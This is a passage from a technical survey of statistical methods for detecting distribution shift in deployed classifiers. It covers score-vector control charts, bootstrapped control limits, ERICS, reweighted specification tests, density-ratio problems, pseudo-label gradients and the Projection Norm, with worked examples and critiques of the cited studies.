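The true change is (2.20, −2.20). The estimate has the right direction but is twice the right size, because the logistic curve is flatter at a probability of 0.9 than at 0.5. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by 0.09 times as much at 0.9, compared with 0.25 times at 0.5. The one-step estimate assumes that the slope stays at 0.09, so it overshoots, and the classifier's probability for every 2 falls to about 0.1. Repeating the full step increases the error, with the log-odds at 2 going from 2.20 to −2.25 and then to 2.43. Halving the first step would give almost exactly the right weights.

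The estimate is more accurate for smaller changes. In the version where the source also contains some 2s, the one-step estimate is (1.04, −0.97) and the true change is (0.87, −0.82), so the estimate is about a fifth longer than the true change.

An operator who only wants an alarm can skip the estimate and use a score test, which checks whether the mean score differs from zero by more than sampling error. Liu, Salmon and Harchaoui (2021), in *Score-Based Change Detection for Gradient-Based Learning Machines*, developed a score test that can detect a change in any number of a model's weights. They showed how to set its false-alarm rate and proved that it is consistent, meaning that its power approaches 100% as the sample grows. The test suits models written in software that computes gradients automatically, which includes most neural networks.

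### Control charts on the score vector

A deployed classifier receives labels one at a time or in small batches, often for years. Factories face a similar problem when they monitor a production process, and engineers there use control charts, which plot a running statistic against a fixed limit. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, applied such a chart to the score vector. Their procedure has five steps:

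1. Fit a preliminary model to labelled data in time order and run the chart over the same data. If it signals a change, discard the data from before the change, or add inputs that explain it, and start again.
2. Split the remaining, stable data into an earlier and a later part. Fit the model to the earlier part, then keep its weights fixed and compute the score vector $s_t$ of each example in the later part.
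3. Update a moving average of the score vectors with each example, and measure how far it is from its usual value $\bar{s}$:

$$z_t = \lambda s_t + (1 - \lambda) z_{t-1}, \qquad T_t^2 = (z_t - \bar{s})^\top\, \hat\Sigma^{-1} (z_t - \bar{s})$$

4. Choose a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, such as 0.001, and set the limit at the value that $T_t^2$ exceeds for that share of the later part. Then continue the chart on new data and raise an alarm when $T_t^2$ exceeds the limit.
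5. After an alarm, chart each weight separately to see which ones need to change.

The constant $\lambda$ determines how quickly old examples lose influence on the average. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 examples. The covariance $\hat\Sigma$ comes from the earlier part of the stable data and the mean $\bar{s}$ from the later part. If both came from the later part, the limit would fit those data too closely and cause extra false alarms. If the mean came from the earlier part, any change between the two parts would raise the limit and hide later shifts.

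For step 5, Zhang and colleagues multiply the score vectors by an inverse information matrix, as in the one-step estimate. Without this, a change in one weight also moves the scores of other weights whose inputs are correlated with its own. They estimate the matrix on the training data, but under covariate shift the curvature on the target can be quite different. In the three-value example, the source matrix gives an estimate of (4.44, −7.64) instead of (4.44, −4.44), which exaggerates the change in slope even more. Computing the matrix from target inputs avoids this extra error once enough target examples are available.

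If a network has more weights than training examples, $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse. In that case, Zhang and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal or monitor only some of the weights, such as those in the last layer.

When the size of the weights is penalised, covariate shift can change the mean score even if the classifier can represent $p(y \mid x)$ exactly. The penalty changes every score vector by the same constant, which cancels when the chart subtracts $\bar{s}$, but the mean of the unpenalised score still depends on the distribution of inputs. In the earlier example of a penalised weight for $x = 0$, the best penalised log-odds were −1.84 instead of the true −2.20, so the unpenalised mean score on the source is −0.018. If 0s fall from half of the inputs to 5%, the mean score becomes −0.002, and the chart would register this as a change.

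### Credit-card defaults before the 2008 crisis

Zhang and colleagues tested the chart on 196,587 credit-card customers of a large financial company. The models used ten inputs, such as credit scores and balances, to predict whether a customer would default within nine months of opening an account. Only 1.8% did, so the researchers counted each default 7.5 times. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on data from 2003 to 2005, set the chart's limits using data from 2006, and monitored from January 2007 to August 2008.

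With logistic regression, the score chart was consistently above its limit from about March 2007, nine months before the stock market began to fall. A similar chart of the classification error did not signal consistently until about January 2008. The neural network gave nearly the same result. In the charts of single weights, the intercept drifted upwards from mid-2006, so customers with the same recorded characteristics seemed to be defaulting more often. The weight on a credit score from an older model drifted downwards.

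The ten-month lead over the error chart is good evidence that the score chart is more sensitive, but weaker evidence that it gives early warning. The dates show when outcomes became known, and the company could record a customer as not having defaulted only nine months after the account opened. The signal in March 2007 therefore comes mostly from accounts opened around June 2006. The data also do not show independently when $p(y \mid x)$ changed, or whether the mix of applicants changed at the same time.

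Zhang and colleagues report that the score chart did better than the error-based methods in every example they simulated, including one where concept shift left the expected error rate unchanged. The error chart cannot detect such a change.

### False alarms when only the inputs change

For a well-specified model without a penalty, the mean score at the true weights stays at zero under covariate shift. $T^2$ can still rise because it also depends on how widely the scores vary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause false alarms.

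In a linear regression with one weight, no intercept, and inputs centred on zero, the score is the noise in the label times the input, up to a constant factor. If covariate shift doubles the spread of the inputs, the best-fitting weight stays the same, but the variance of the score becomes four times as large. The chart then exceeds its limit for about 1 example in 10, if it used to do so for 1 in 1,000.

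Zhang and colleagues suggest also charting individual weights, arguing that those charts are more robust to a change in variance. They would not be more robust in this regression, because $T^2$ is the square of the distance from the centre line on the single-weight chart, so both charts cross their limits at the same moments. The single-weight chart still makes the cause easier to see, because a larger variance scatters the average on both sides of the centre line, while a change in the mean keeps it on one side.

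The Wald test avoids the problem by estimating the target covariance from target data. A chart could do the same by updating $\hat\Sigma$ on recent examples, but its limit would be noisier while those examples accumulate.

### Setting the limit by bootstrap

The chart's limit is also hard to estimate without a lot of data. With $\alpha = 0.001$, only 1 in 1,000 of the examples set aside to estimate the limit should exceed it, so even several thousand examples give a poor estimate. Setting them aside also leaves fewer for training.

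Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, keep the same statistic but calculate the limit by resampling the training data. They draw $n$ examples with replacement from the $n$ available and refit the model to them. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, and the remaining 37% serve as future data. They then draw a stream of score vectors from this 37%, run the chart on it, and record $T^2$ at each step. Repeating the refit 100 times, with 200 streams for each, gives 20,000 values of $T^2$ at every step. The limit for that step is the value that a share $\alpha$ of them exceed. The operator can then train the deployed model on all the data.

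The refits account for error in the weights, and the streams account for randomness in future examples. One distortion remains. Each stream comes from a remainder of only about $0.37n$ examples, whose average score differs by chance from the average over all possible future data. Wu and Apley showed that this inflates the covariance of the moving average at step $i$ by the factor

$$k = \frac{a_i + 3.72\,b_i/n}{a_i + b_i/n}, \qquad a_i = \lambda\,\frac{1-r^{2i}}{2-\lambda}, \qquad b_i = (1-r^i)^2, \qquad r = 1-\lambda$$

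The term $a_i$ reflects the ordinary variance of a moving average, and $b_i/n$ in the denominator comes from error in the fitted weights. The constant 3.72 is 1 + 1/0.368, and its second term is due to the small remainder. With 2,000 examples and $\lambda = 0.01$, $k$ settles at about 1.25, so an uncorrected limit would be roughly 25% too high. The correction divides each resampled average by $\sqrt{k}$. According to the paper's abstract, the uncorrected method underestimates variability, but the paper's theorem and experiments show that it sets the limit too high and misses real shifts.

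The simplest experiment fits a line with slope 16 and intercept 5 to 2,000 points. After 200 new observations, half of the data begin to follow a second line with slope 12 and intercept 3, while the inputs keep the same distribution. In a typical run, the chart raised an alarm about 57 observations after the change. Over 50 repetitions without a change, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 0.001. The original method of splitting the data gave a rate above 0.06.

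In the harder experiment, a neural network predicts the energy of two masses joined by springs from their recorded motion. Wu and Apley trained a network with four hidden layers on 3,000 simulated motions and charted only the 33 weights of its last layer. They then made both masses heavier and one spring stiffer. In 8,000 simulated runs, the false-alarm rate before the change stayed at or below about 0.001, and the probability of detection afterwards rose towards 100%, more slowly when the measurements were noisy. Using the limits from the original method led to faster detection, but at one noise level the false-alarm rate was nearly 100 times the target, so comparing the speeds is not very informative.

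Computing the bootstrapped limits took 3.2 minutes on one machine and an estimated 0.7 minutes when split across ten tasks, about the same as the original method. Refitting a large network 100 times would take far more computing time.

The false-alarm rate in these experiments is the probability that the chart is above its limit at any one observation. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001, an operator who labels 1,000 examples a week should expect the chart to be above its limit for about one of them. Successive values are strongly correlated, so these crossings come in clusters, and the average time between separate false alarms is longer than a week. Wu and Apley did not calculate this average run length because the nested resampling required too much computation.

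### ERICS and weights as random variables

The charts keep the deployed weights fixed. Many systems for data streams instead update the weights with every new batch, so a detector can track the actual changes in them. Haug and Kasneci (2020) introduced such a detector, ERICS (Effective and Robust Identification of Concept Shift), in *Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams*.

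ERICS treats each weight as a random variable. Haug and Kasneci tested a version in which the classifier is a probit model, a close relative of logistic regression, and each weight $k$ has an independent normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The variance represents uncertainty about the weight's best value. ERICS updates the means and variances on each batch of labelled examples, using gradient steps that raise the likelihood of the labels.

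If $q_t$ is the joint distribution of the weights after batch $t$, ERICS measures the change from the previous batch as

$$D_t = \big|\,h(q_t) - h(q_{t-1}) + \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1})\,\big|$$

The entropy $h$ grows with the uncertainty about the weights, so the first two terms measure how much that uncertainty has changed. The KL term measures how far the distribution has moved. For $K$ independent normal weights, the logarithms cancel and the formula becomes

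$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\left|\,\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sigma_{t,k}^2 + (\mu_{t,k} - \mu_{t-1,k})^2}{\sigma_{t-1,k}^2} - K\,\right|$$

If the variances stay the same, $D_t$ is half the sum of the squared changes in the means, each divided by its variance. A change of the same size therefore adds more to $D_t$ when the model was more certain about the weight.

$D_t$ can be zero even when the two distributions differ, although Haug and Kasneci argue otherwise. For example, if a weight's variance falls from 1.0 to 0.8 while its mean moves by 0.45, the two changes cancel and $D_t$ is almost exactly zero. Their derivation of the measure from a change in $p(y \mid x)$ also has a gap, because one step replaces the quantity of interest with the difference between two integrals that both equal 1. $D_t$ is still a reasonable measure of movement, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

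To reduce noise, ERICS averages $D_t$ over the last $M$ batches. The alarm rule adds up the changes in this average, $\mathrm{MA}_t$, over a window of $W$ batches. The sum equals the difference between the latest and earliest values, so the rule is

$$\mathrm{MA}_t - \mathrm{MA}_{t-W} > \alpha_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a threshold, not a false-alarm rate. After an alarm, ERICS sets it to the size of the rise that caused the alarm, so that the model can adapt without triggering further ones. The threshold then shrinks with each batch:

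$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{t-1}\,(1 - \beta\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of batches since the last alarm. With $\beta = 0.0001$, the value that Haug and Kasneci suggest as a starting point, the threshold halves after about 118 batches. It keeps falling towards zero, and eventually a small random rise is enough for an alarm. The weights should settle down during a stable period, which makes rises smaller, but no setting of $M$, $W$ or $\beta$ corresponds to a chosen false-alarm rate.

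### How ERICS compared with error-based detectors

Haug and Kasneci tested ERICS on four synthetic streams of 100,000 examples with sudden, gradual, incremental or mixed shifts. They also used five real data sets, which they shuffled to remove any natural shift. They then added a sudden shift after every fifth of the real data by randomly permuting the values of the most informative half of the features. They compared ERICS with six detectors that monitor classification errors. The table includes two of these detectors. One uses a moving average of the error, and the other, ADWIN, adjusts the length of its window of recent data.

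| Delay in batches | ERICS | Moving average of errors | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA (synthetic) | 52.8 | 0.3 | 34.6 |
| Agrawal (synthetic) | 71.3 | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Hyperplane (synthetic) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 42.3 |
| Mixed (synthetic) | 34.0 | 11.6 | 28.0 |
| Spambase | 7.4 | 30.0 | 79.0 |
| Adult | 2.6 | 172.6 | 63.2 |
| Human activity | 13.1 | 1.6 | 372.5 |
| KDD | 22.0 | 0.6 | 50.4 |
| Dota | 44.0 | 43.4 | 25.3 |
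| Mean | 27.7 | 29.2 | 79.1 |

ERICS had the lowest mean delay, and the other four detectors averaged between 132 and 162 batches. But ERICS's lead over the moving average of errors depends on one data set, Adult. Without Adult, the means are 30.8 batches for ERICS and 11.2 for the moving average, which was also faster on six of the nine data sets.

A short delay isn't useful if a detector raises alarms all the time, and one of the error-based methods raised them at almost every step on four data sets. Haug and Kasneci therefore also counted how many alarms fell within a given number of batches after a real shift, and how many shifts had such an alarm. ERICS eventually detected more than 90% of the shifts, and it had the best balance of missed shifts and false alarms when the range was above 30 batches. Haug and Kasneci did not measure how often ERICS raises an alarm on a long stream without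 a shift.

The comparison also favours ERICS because Haug and Kasneci tuned its settings for each data set but ran the other detectors with default settings. The other detectors also monitored a different classifier, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. This could have helped or hurt them, since the tree adapts faster than the probit model. The results show that changes in the weights can reveal a shift at least as reliably as errors in some conditions, but a fair ranking would need equal tuning and the same classifier.

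### Whether an alarm means concept shift

Zhang and colleagues present their chart as a detector of concept shift, and Haug and Kasneci do the same for ERICS. The chart relies on the mean score changing if and only if $p(y \mid x)$ changes, which holds, at least for small changes, when the model is well specified and fitted without a penalty. If the model is misspecified, covariate shift can also move the best-fitting weights, and both methods then detect the movement.

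The three-value example is a counterexample, since $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same while the mean score goes from zero to (−0.2, −0.4). The source in that example has no 2s, but the mean score also moves, to (−0.06, −0.15), when all three values occur in both source and target. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the chart would then cross its limit after roughly 100 labelled target examples and settle at more than twice the limit.

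The same shift could also affect ERICS. A probit model that has learned from 0s and 1s has an intercept of −1.28 and a slope of 1.28. If the stream changes to 1s and 2s, the updates push both weights towards 0, and ERICS raises an alarm when the weights move fast enough. Even in a well-specified model, inputs with a wider spread produce larger random gradients, so the weights fluctuate more from batch to batch and $D_t$ can rise.

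Wu and Apley prove a more general result, that the mean score becomes nonzero after any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels that changes the model's unique best-fitting parameters. They use this to argue that the chart can still detect concept shift when the model is misspecified. But the theorem applies equally when only the input distribution changes, so the chart cannot distinguish concept shift from covariate shift.

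The experiments don't settle the matter, because they mostly test whether a detector notices concept shift, not whether it raises an alarm when there is none. Wu and Apley's simple linear experiment changes only $p(y \mid x)$, but their experiment with masses and springs alters the recorded motions as well as the energy, so the inputs shift too. Haug and Kasneci permuted features in real data, which broke those features' links to the other features as well as to the label, so $p(x)$ also changed. They came closest to isolating concept shift with images of handwritten 3s and 8s, where they swapped which digit counted as the positive class halfway through. ERICS raised its alarms mainly for the pixels that differ between the two digits. Neither pair of researchers tested a shift in the inputs alone.

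Zhang and colleagues suggest following up an alarm with a separate test for covariate shift. If that test has high power and finds no change in the inputs, concept shift is the likely cause. If the inputs have changed, the cause remains unclear. An operator with labelled source data can then apply the earlier comparison of a reweighted source fit with a target fit to mean scores, which avoids the refitting:

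$$\mathbb{E}_T[s(\theta_0; x, y)] - \mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,s(\theta_0; x, y)\right]$$

In the three-value example with overlap, both terms are (−0.06, −0.15), so the difference is zero. As with the refitted weights, a difference larger than sampling error suggests a change in $p(y \mid x)$ if the density ratio is accurate. If the source contains no 2s, the reweighted term is undefined, and we cannot tell whether the probability at 2 has changed or was always 0.5, even with many target labels.

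## Estimating the weight change without new labels

Without target labels, an operator cannot refit the classifier to the target data or compute its score vectors there. Under covariate shift, the operator can estimate the classifier weights that fit the target best by refitting on labelled source data, with each example weighted by the density ratio. Alternatively, the operator can treat the deployed classifier's predictions on the target inputs as labels. These pseudo-labels require no density ratio, but the distance computed from them does not estimate the needed weight change.

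### Refitting to reweighted source data

Write $r(x)$ for the density ratio. The operator fits the classifier to the source data twice. The first fit counts every example equally and gives the weights $\hat\theta_S$. The second multiplies each example's loss by its density ratio:

$$\hat\theta_r = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S} r(x_i)\left[-\log f_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

The distance between $\hat\theta_S$ and $\hat\theta_r$ estimates the needed weight change. In the three-value example with overlap, the density ratios for 0, 1 and 2 are 0.22, 1 and 4.5. With enough source data, the reweighted fit is the same as a fit to labelled target data, and the measured change is 1.20. With 1,000 source examples and known density ratios, the standard error of the change along its own direction is about 0.15.

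In practice the operator has to estimate the density ratio from the two sets of inputs. Kato and Kawarazaki use a method that searches for the function $g$ with the lowest value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[g(x)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_T\!\left[g(x)\right]$$

Apart from a constant, this is half the mean squared difference between $g$ and the true density ratio on the source data. Both averages involve only inputs, so the method needs no labels.

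An inaccurate density ratio does less harm when the classifier is well-specified and the source data determine its weights. Multiplying each example's loss by any positive function of the input then leaves the best-fitting weights unchanged, so a wrong ratio adds noise but no systematic difference between the two fits. If the classifier is misspecified, a wrong ratio gives the weights that best fit a distribution other than the target.

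### A specification test from survey statistics

Statisticians compared fits in this way before the term "covariate shift" existed. *Additional Topics on Linear Regression*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Hong Kong, traces the comparison to a test that Hausman published in 1978 and that White adapted in 1980 and 1981. A large difference between ordinary and reweighted least squares counts as evidence against the linear model. The statistic is

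$$W_r = (\hat\theta_r - \hat\theta_S)^\top \left[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_r) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_S)\right]^{-1} (\hat\theta_r - \hat\theta_S)$$

In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per weight if the model is correct and the noise has the same variance at every input.

The Wald test for labelled target data added the variances of the two fits because they used separate samples. Here both fits use the same source examples. When the model is correct and the noise is constant, the ordinary fit is more precise, and the extra error from reweighting is uncorrelated with the ordinary fit's error. The variance of the difference is therefore the variance of the reweighted fit minus that of the ordinary fit.

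White recommended factors that are large where the linear model fits badly, because they make the test more powerful. In shift detection, the target distribution determines the factors, so the test has power only against model errors that matter for that target, which are the errors an operator wants to know about. Kato and Kawarazaki note that taking the factors from the target inputs also prevents an analyst from trying many sets of factors until the test rejects the model, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

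DuMouchel and Duncan (1981), in *Using Sample Survey Weights in Multiple Regression Analyses of Stratified Samples*, developed the test for surveys that include some groups more often than others. Survey statisticians usually correct for this by multiplying each respondent's contribution by a factor inversely proportional to their chance of selection. Up to a constant, this factor is the density ratio of the national population (the target) to the sample (the source). DuMouchel and Duncan showed that ordinary regression software can run the test. For each input, the analyst adds an extra input equal to the original multiplied by the density ratio, then tests whether the extra inputs improve the fit.

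DuMouchel and Duncan applied it to a model of how many years of schooling 658 young Americans had completed. The survey had deliberately included many low-income families, so the factors ranged from 1 to 83. The extra terms improved the fit with a p-value of 0.056, and the largest differences between the two fits involved the mother's education, local unemployment, and groups defined by race and sex. They then let the effect of unemployment differ by race and the effect of the mother's education be curved and differ by sex. The p-value rose to 0.49. This pattern is expected under covariate shift when a model becomes flexible enough to fit both distributions. The p-value of 0.49 is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because they used the same data to choose the new terms and to check them. In a further 209 siblings, the results were similar, but one of the new interactions changed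 sign.

*Are Survey Weights Needed?* (Bollen, Biemer and colleagues, 2016) reviews tests of whether reweighting is necessary. It reports that researchers rarely use these tests and sometimes follow the custom of their field instead.

### Getting the variance right

The subtraction in $W_r$ can make the statistic unreliable. The guide to svytest, an R package, applies the test to a survey of household spending. With a variance formula that assumes constant noise, the statistic is 15.3 and the p-value is 0.018. With a formula designed to allow for unequal noise, the statistic on the same data is 62,288. This is probably because the subtraction is valid only when the noise is constant. Otherwise, the difference between the two variance matrices may not be a valid variance matrix, and if it is close to zero in some direction, its inverse is very large.

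For a classifier, the subtraction is valid when the model is well-specified. A safer method estimates the variance of the difference directly. Each source example shifts the two fits by slightly different amounts, and the difference between these shifts is approximately

$$d_i = H_r^{-1}\,r(x_i)\,s(\hat\theta_r; x_i, y_i) - H_S^{-1}\,s(\hat\theta_S; x_i, y_i)$$

where $s$ is the score vector, and $H_S$ and $H_r$ are the average curvatures of the ordinary and reweighted losses. The sum of $d_i d_i^\top$ over the source examples, divided by $n_S^2$, estimates the variance of $\hat\theta_r - \hat\theta_S$. It is never negative, and it doesn't require a well-specified classifier. It does treat the density ratio as known, so it leaves out the error from estimating the ratio.

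The statistic Kato and Kawarazaki use adds the variances of the two fits. It also uses a variance for the reweighted fit that would be correct only if examples with larger density ratios had less noise, a mistake DuMouchel and Duncan had warned against. When the density ratios are mild, the sum is much too large, so the statistic is too small.

Their simulations confirm this. One of their models was correct and had seven coefficients, so its statistic should average 7, but it never exceeded 1.4 at any of 13 sample sizes from 100 to 3,000. A chi-squared variable with seven degrees of freedom is below 1.4 less than 2% of the time. The test therefore had little power. They also fitted five misspecified models to the same data, with squared errors on the target between about 1.8 and 5.3 times the noise variance, and the test rejected only 2 of the 65 fits. It did better on a second set of simulated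 data, rejecting all five misspecified models at the largest sample size.

By contrast, the simulations in the svytest guide used the version that subtracts the variances. With samples of 100 or 200, it raised false alarms between 2.9% and 5.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Those simulations used known factors, though. When Kato and Kawarazaki estimated the factors, the statistics for all five misspecified models on the first data set were between 3 and 7 at a sample size of 1,750, below 0.1 at 2,000 and 2,250, and above 8 at 2,500. The fits at each sample size shared one estimated density ratio, so a poor estimate of that ratio is the most likely cause of the swings.

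Their results on real data were also erratic. They divided records from a study of class sizes in Tennessee into source and target in seven proportions. In every division, the test rejected the model with by far the largest error. For a regression on three inputs, the statistic ranged from 4.3 to 287, and the test rejected the model in three of the seven.

### Large density ratios and missing overlap

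One way to quantify the noise from large density ratios is the effective sample size, which approximates how many equally counted examples a reweighted sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i r(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i r(x_i)^2}$$

In the three-value example with overlap, 1,000 reweighted source examples are about as informative as 400 unweighted ones. DuMouchel and Duncan cite a bound for linear regression, which says that reweighting can multiply the variance of an estimate by at most $(1+R)^2/4R$, where $R$ is the largest density ratio divided by the smallest. The bound is 5.6 for the three-value example and 21 for the survey of schooling.

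The problem grows quickly with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed with unit variance, and the shift moves each mean by one standard deviation. With one input, the effective sample size is about 37% of the source sample. Each further input multiplies it by about 0.37, so with ten inputs, 100,000 source examples have an effective sample size below five.

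As an alternative to raising the density ratios to a power, Kimura and Hino describe the relative density ratio, which replaces $p_S(x)$ in the denominator with a mixture of the two distributions:

$$r_\lambda(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{\lambda\,p_S(x) + (1-\lambda)\,p_T(x)}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the ordinary density ratio, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it cannot exceed 2. In the three-value example, $\lambda = 0.5$ makes the estimate more stable by raising the effective sample size from 400 to about 780. But the classifier is then refit to a distribution between source and target, so the detector underestimates the change, and the measured value falls from 1.20 to 0.69.

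When an input is very rare in the source, a single label can determine the result. Suppose 2s make up 0.1% of the source, 0s and 1s share the rest equally, and the target is still 10% 0s, 45% 1s and 45% 2s. Each 2 has a density ratio of 450 and is equally likely to be labelled positive or negative. A source sample of 1,000 examples contains one 2 on average. If it contains exactly one and the other examples match their expected proportions, the refitted slope is 3.91 when the 2 is labelled positive and −1.22 when it is labelled negative, compared with a correct slope of 0.52.

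37% of such samples contain no 2s. The refit then uses only 0s and 1s, which logistic regression can fit exactly, so the two fits are identical and the measured change is zero, although the needed change is 2.14. Missing overlap can therefore cause the detector to measure no change when a change is needed. The calculation does not reveal the problem because it evaluates the density ratio only at source examples.

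The density ratios should average 1 over the source distribution, and a lower average can indicate that part of the target lies outside the source. For example, if the source cannot produce 2s, the true ratios at 0 and 1 are 0.2 and 0.9, and their average is 0.55 because 45% of the target lies outside the source. An estimator that forces the average to equal 1 would hide this problem.

Even with perfect overlap, the method misses concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged, because every density ratio is then 1 and the two fits are identical. If the input distribution and $p(y \mid x)$ both change, the method may raise an alarm, but it estimates the weights the target would need if only the input distribution had changed.

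### Why soft pseudo-labels give no gradient

Pseudo-labels avoid the density ratio, so they can be used on images and text and where the source lacks some target inputs. The obvious way to use them is to start from the deployed weights $\theta_0$, treat the predicted probabilities as the true ones, and compute the gradient that refitting would follow. That gradient is always zero. For any input $x$, the average score vector under the classifier's own probabilities is

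$$\sum_y f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(y \mid x)\Big|_{\theta_0} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y f_\theta(y \mid x)\Big|_{\theta_0} = \nabla_\theta\,1 = 0$$

The first step holds because the gradient of a function's logarithm is the function's gradient divided by the function. The second holds because the probabilities of all the labels sum to 1 for any weights. The result applies to every input separately, so no change in the input distribution can make the average nonzero. It also applies however wrong the classifier is, because a classifier that assigns probability 0.9 to a label whose true probability is 0.5 still fits its own predictions perfectly.

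Hard pseudo-labels, which keep only the most probable label, give a nonzero gradient. In logistic regression, an input with a reported probability of 0.9 gets the pseudo-label 1, so the label and the prediction differ by 0.1, and a gradient step moves the reported probability towards 1. This happens on source data too, so the gradient is evidence of a shift only if it differs from its usual value on the source.

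The direction of this gradient helps little in finding the needed change. In the three-value example without overlap, the classifier outputs 0.9 for every input of 2, and the mean score on these inputs with true labels is −0.4 times (1, 2). With hard pseudo-labels it is 0.1 times (1, 2), which points the opposite way. Following it would make the classifier even more overconfident.

### Gradient norms as predictors of error

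The length of the hard pseudo-label gradient can still indicate the error rate. At the clinic, each patient affects only one of the two weights, and the length of that patient's gradient is 1 minus the probability of the predicted label. This is 0.31 for a feverish patient and 0.03 for the others. The average length is 0.10 on the source data and 0.17 after the covariate shift. These averages exactly equal the error rates because the classifier gives the true probabilities, which the shift does not change. The needed weight change is zero in both cases, so the average length here predicts the error rate but not whether to refit the classifier.

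Under other kinds of shift, the average length no longer matches the error rate. Label shift at the clinic produces the same inputs as the covariate shift, so the average length is again 0.17, but the error rate is 10%. Under concept shift, the average length stays at 0.10 while the error rate doubles to 20%.

In a neural network, the norm, or length, of the gradient for the last layer's weights is the product of two terms. The first is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the pseudo-label, which is small when the network is confident. The second is the length of the feature vector that the earlier layers compute from the input. The gradient norm can therefore respond to unusually large or small features even when confidence is unchanged. When the network is confidently wrong, the first term is close to zero, so the gradient norm tends to be small for the errors an operator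 most needs to be warned about.

A detector can either average the lengths of the gradients or take the length of their average. With the second method, gradients of examples with different pseudo-labels can cancel out, so a small value may mean that the classifier is confident or only that its uncertain predictions are balanced between labels.

### The Projection Norm

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, used hard pseudo-labels in a different way. Their method retrains a network from an earlier starting point and measures where it ends up. It suits networks that developers have fine-tuned, which means that they took a network already trained on a large general data set and trained it further for a specific task. The steps are:

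1. Use the deployed classifier to assign a hard pseudo-label to each of $m$ target inputs.
2. Take a fresh copy of the pre-trained network, as it was before fine-tuning, and fine-tune it on the pseudo-labelled target inputs. Call the resulting weights $\tilde\theta$.
3. Fine-tune another copy in the same way on $m$ labelled source examples. Call these weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance between the two:

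$$\text{ProjNorm} = \lVert \theta_{\text{ref}} - \tilde\theta \rVert_2$$

Both copies start from the same weights because networks trained from different random starting points can have very different weights even when they make the same predictions. The reference copy uses only $m$ source examples so that both copies get the same amount of training. The operator can skip step 3 and use the deployed weights as the reference, which worked equally well or slightly better in the experiments. Even without a shift, the distance between the two copies is not zero, because they learn from different examples.

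### What the distance measures in a linear model

Yu and colleagues explain the method with a linear regression that has more weights than training examples. They assume covariate shift and labels without noise, so a single weight vector $\theta_*$ gives the right output for every source and target input. Many weight vectors fit the source data perfectly, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. This is $P\theta_*$, where $P$ projects onto the directions in which the source inputs vary. The deployed weights therefore match $\theta_*$ in those directions and are zero in all others.

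Refitting a linear model from zero weights to the deployed model's predictions on the target inputs projects the deployed weights $\hat\theta$ a second time, onto the directions in which the target inputs vary. If $\tilde P$ is that projection, the refitted weights are $\tilde P\hat\theta$, and the linear version of the Projection Norm is $\lVert \hat\theta - \tilde P\hat\theta \rVert$. It measures how much of the deployed weights is not recovered by refitting on the target inputs.

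A model with three weights shows how this differs from the needed change. Let the true weights be $(a, b, c)$. The source inputs vary in the first two directions, and the target inputs vary in the first and third.

| | Weights | Distance from deployed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | $(a, b, 0)$ | 0 |
| Refit from zero to pseudo-labels | $(a, 0, 0)$ | $\lvert b\rvert$ |
| Refit from zero to true target labels | $(a, 0, c)$ | $\sqrt{b^2 + c^2}$ |
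| Nearest weights that fit the target | $(a, b, c)$ | $\lvert c\rvert$ |

The needed weight change is $|c|$, the weight on the direction that the source lacks. The squared error on the target is $c^2$ times the average square of the third input. The Projection Norm is $|b|$, the weight on the direction that the target lacks. It cannot depend on $c$, because neither the source labels nor the pseudo-labels contain any information about $c$.

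The method predicts the error only if $|b|$ and $|c|$ are similar. Yu and colleagues explicitly assume this by requiring the true weights to have the same length when projected onto the source directions as when projected onto the target directions. They also assume that source and target share their main directions of variation and that the remaining directions don't overlap. Under these assumptions, they prove that the target error divided by the squared distance lies between the smallest and largest variances of the target inputs in the directions that the source lacks.

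To check the assumptions, they approximated an image network by a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output. On most of the corrupted image sets, the two projected lengths were within a factor of two of each other. Roughly the first 200 directions of variation were well aligned, and later ones were increasingly close to perpendicular. The linear version of the distance also predicted the real network's error well, though less accurately than the full method.

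The linear model also suggests why confidence can fail to reflect error. In a simulation, Yu and colleagues made the target inputs vary in 500 directions in which the source inputs did not, one of which affected the label. The error grew as the variation in these directions increased. The deployed model had zero weight on these directions, so its outputs and confidence did not change, but the linear Projection Norm rose with the error.

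### How well the Projection Norm predicted error

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The target sets were the test images after 18 types of corruption, such as snow, blur and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three image networks, ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG11, on the clean images. They also tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The target sets for these models came from other collections of sentence pairs.

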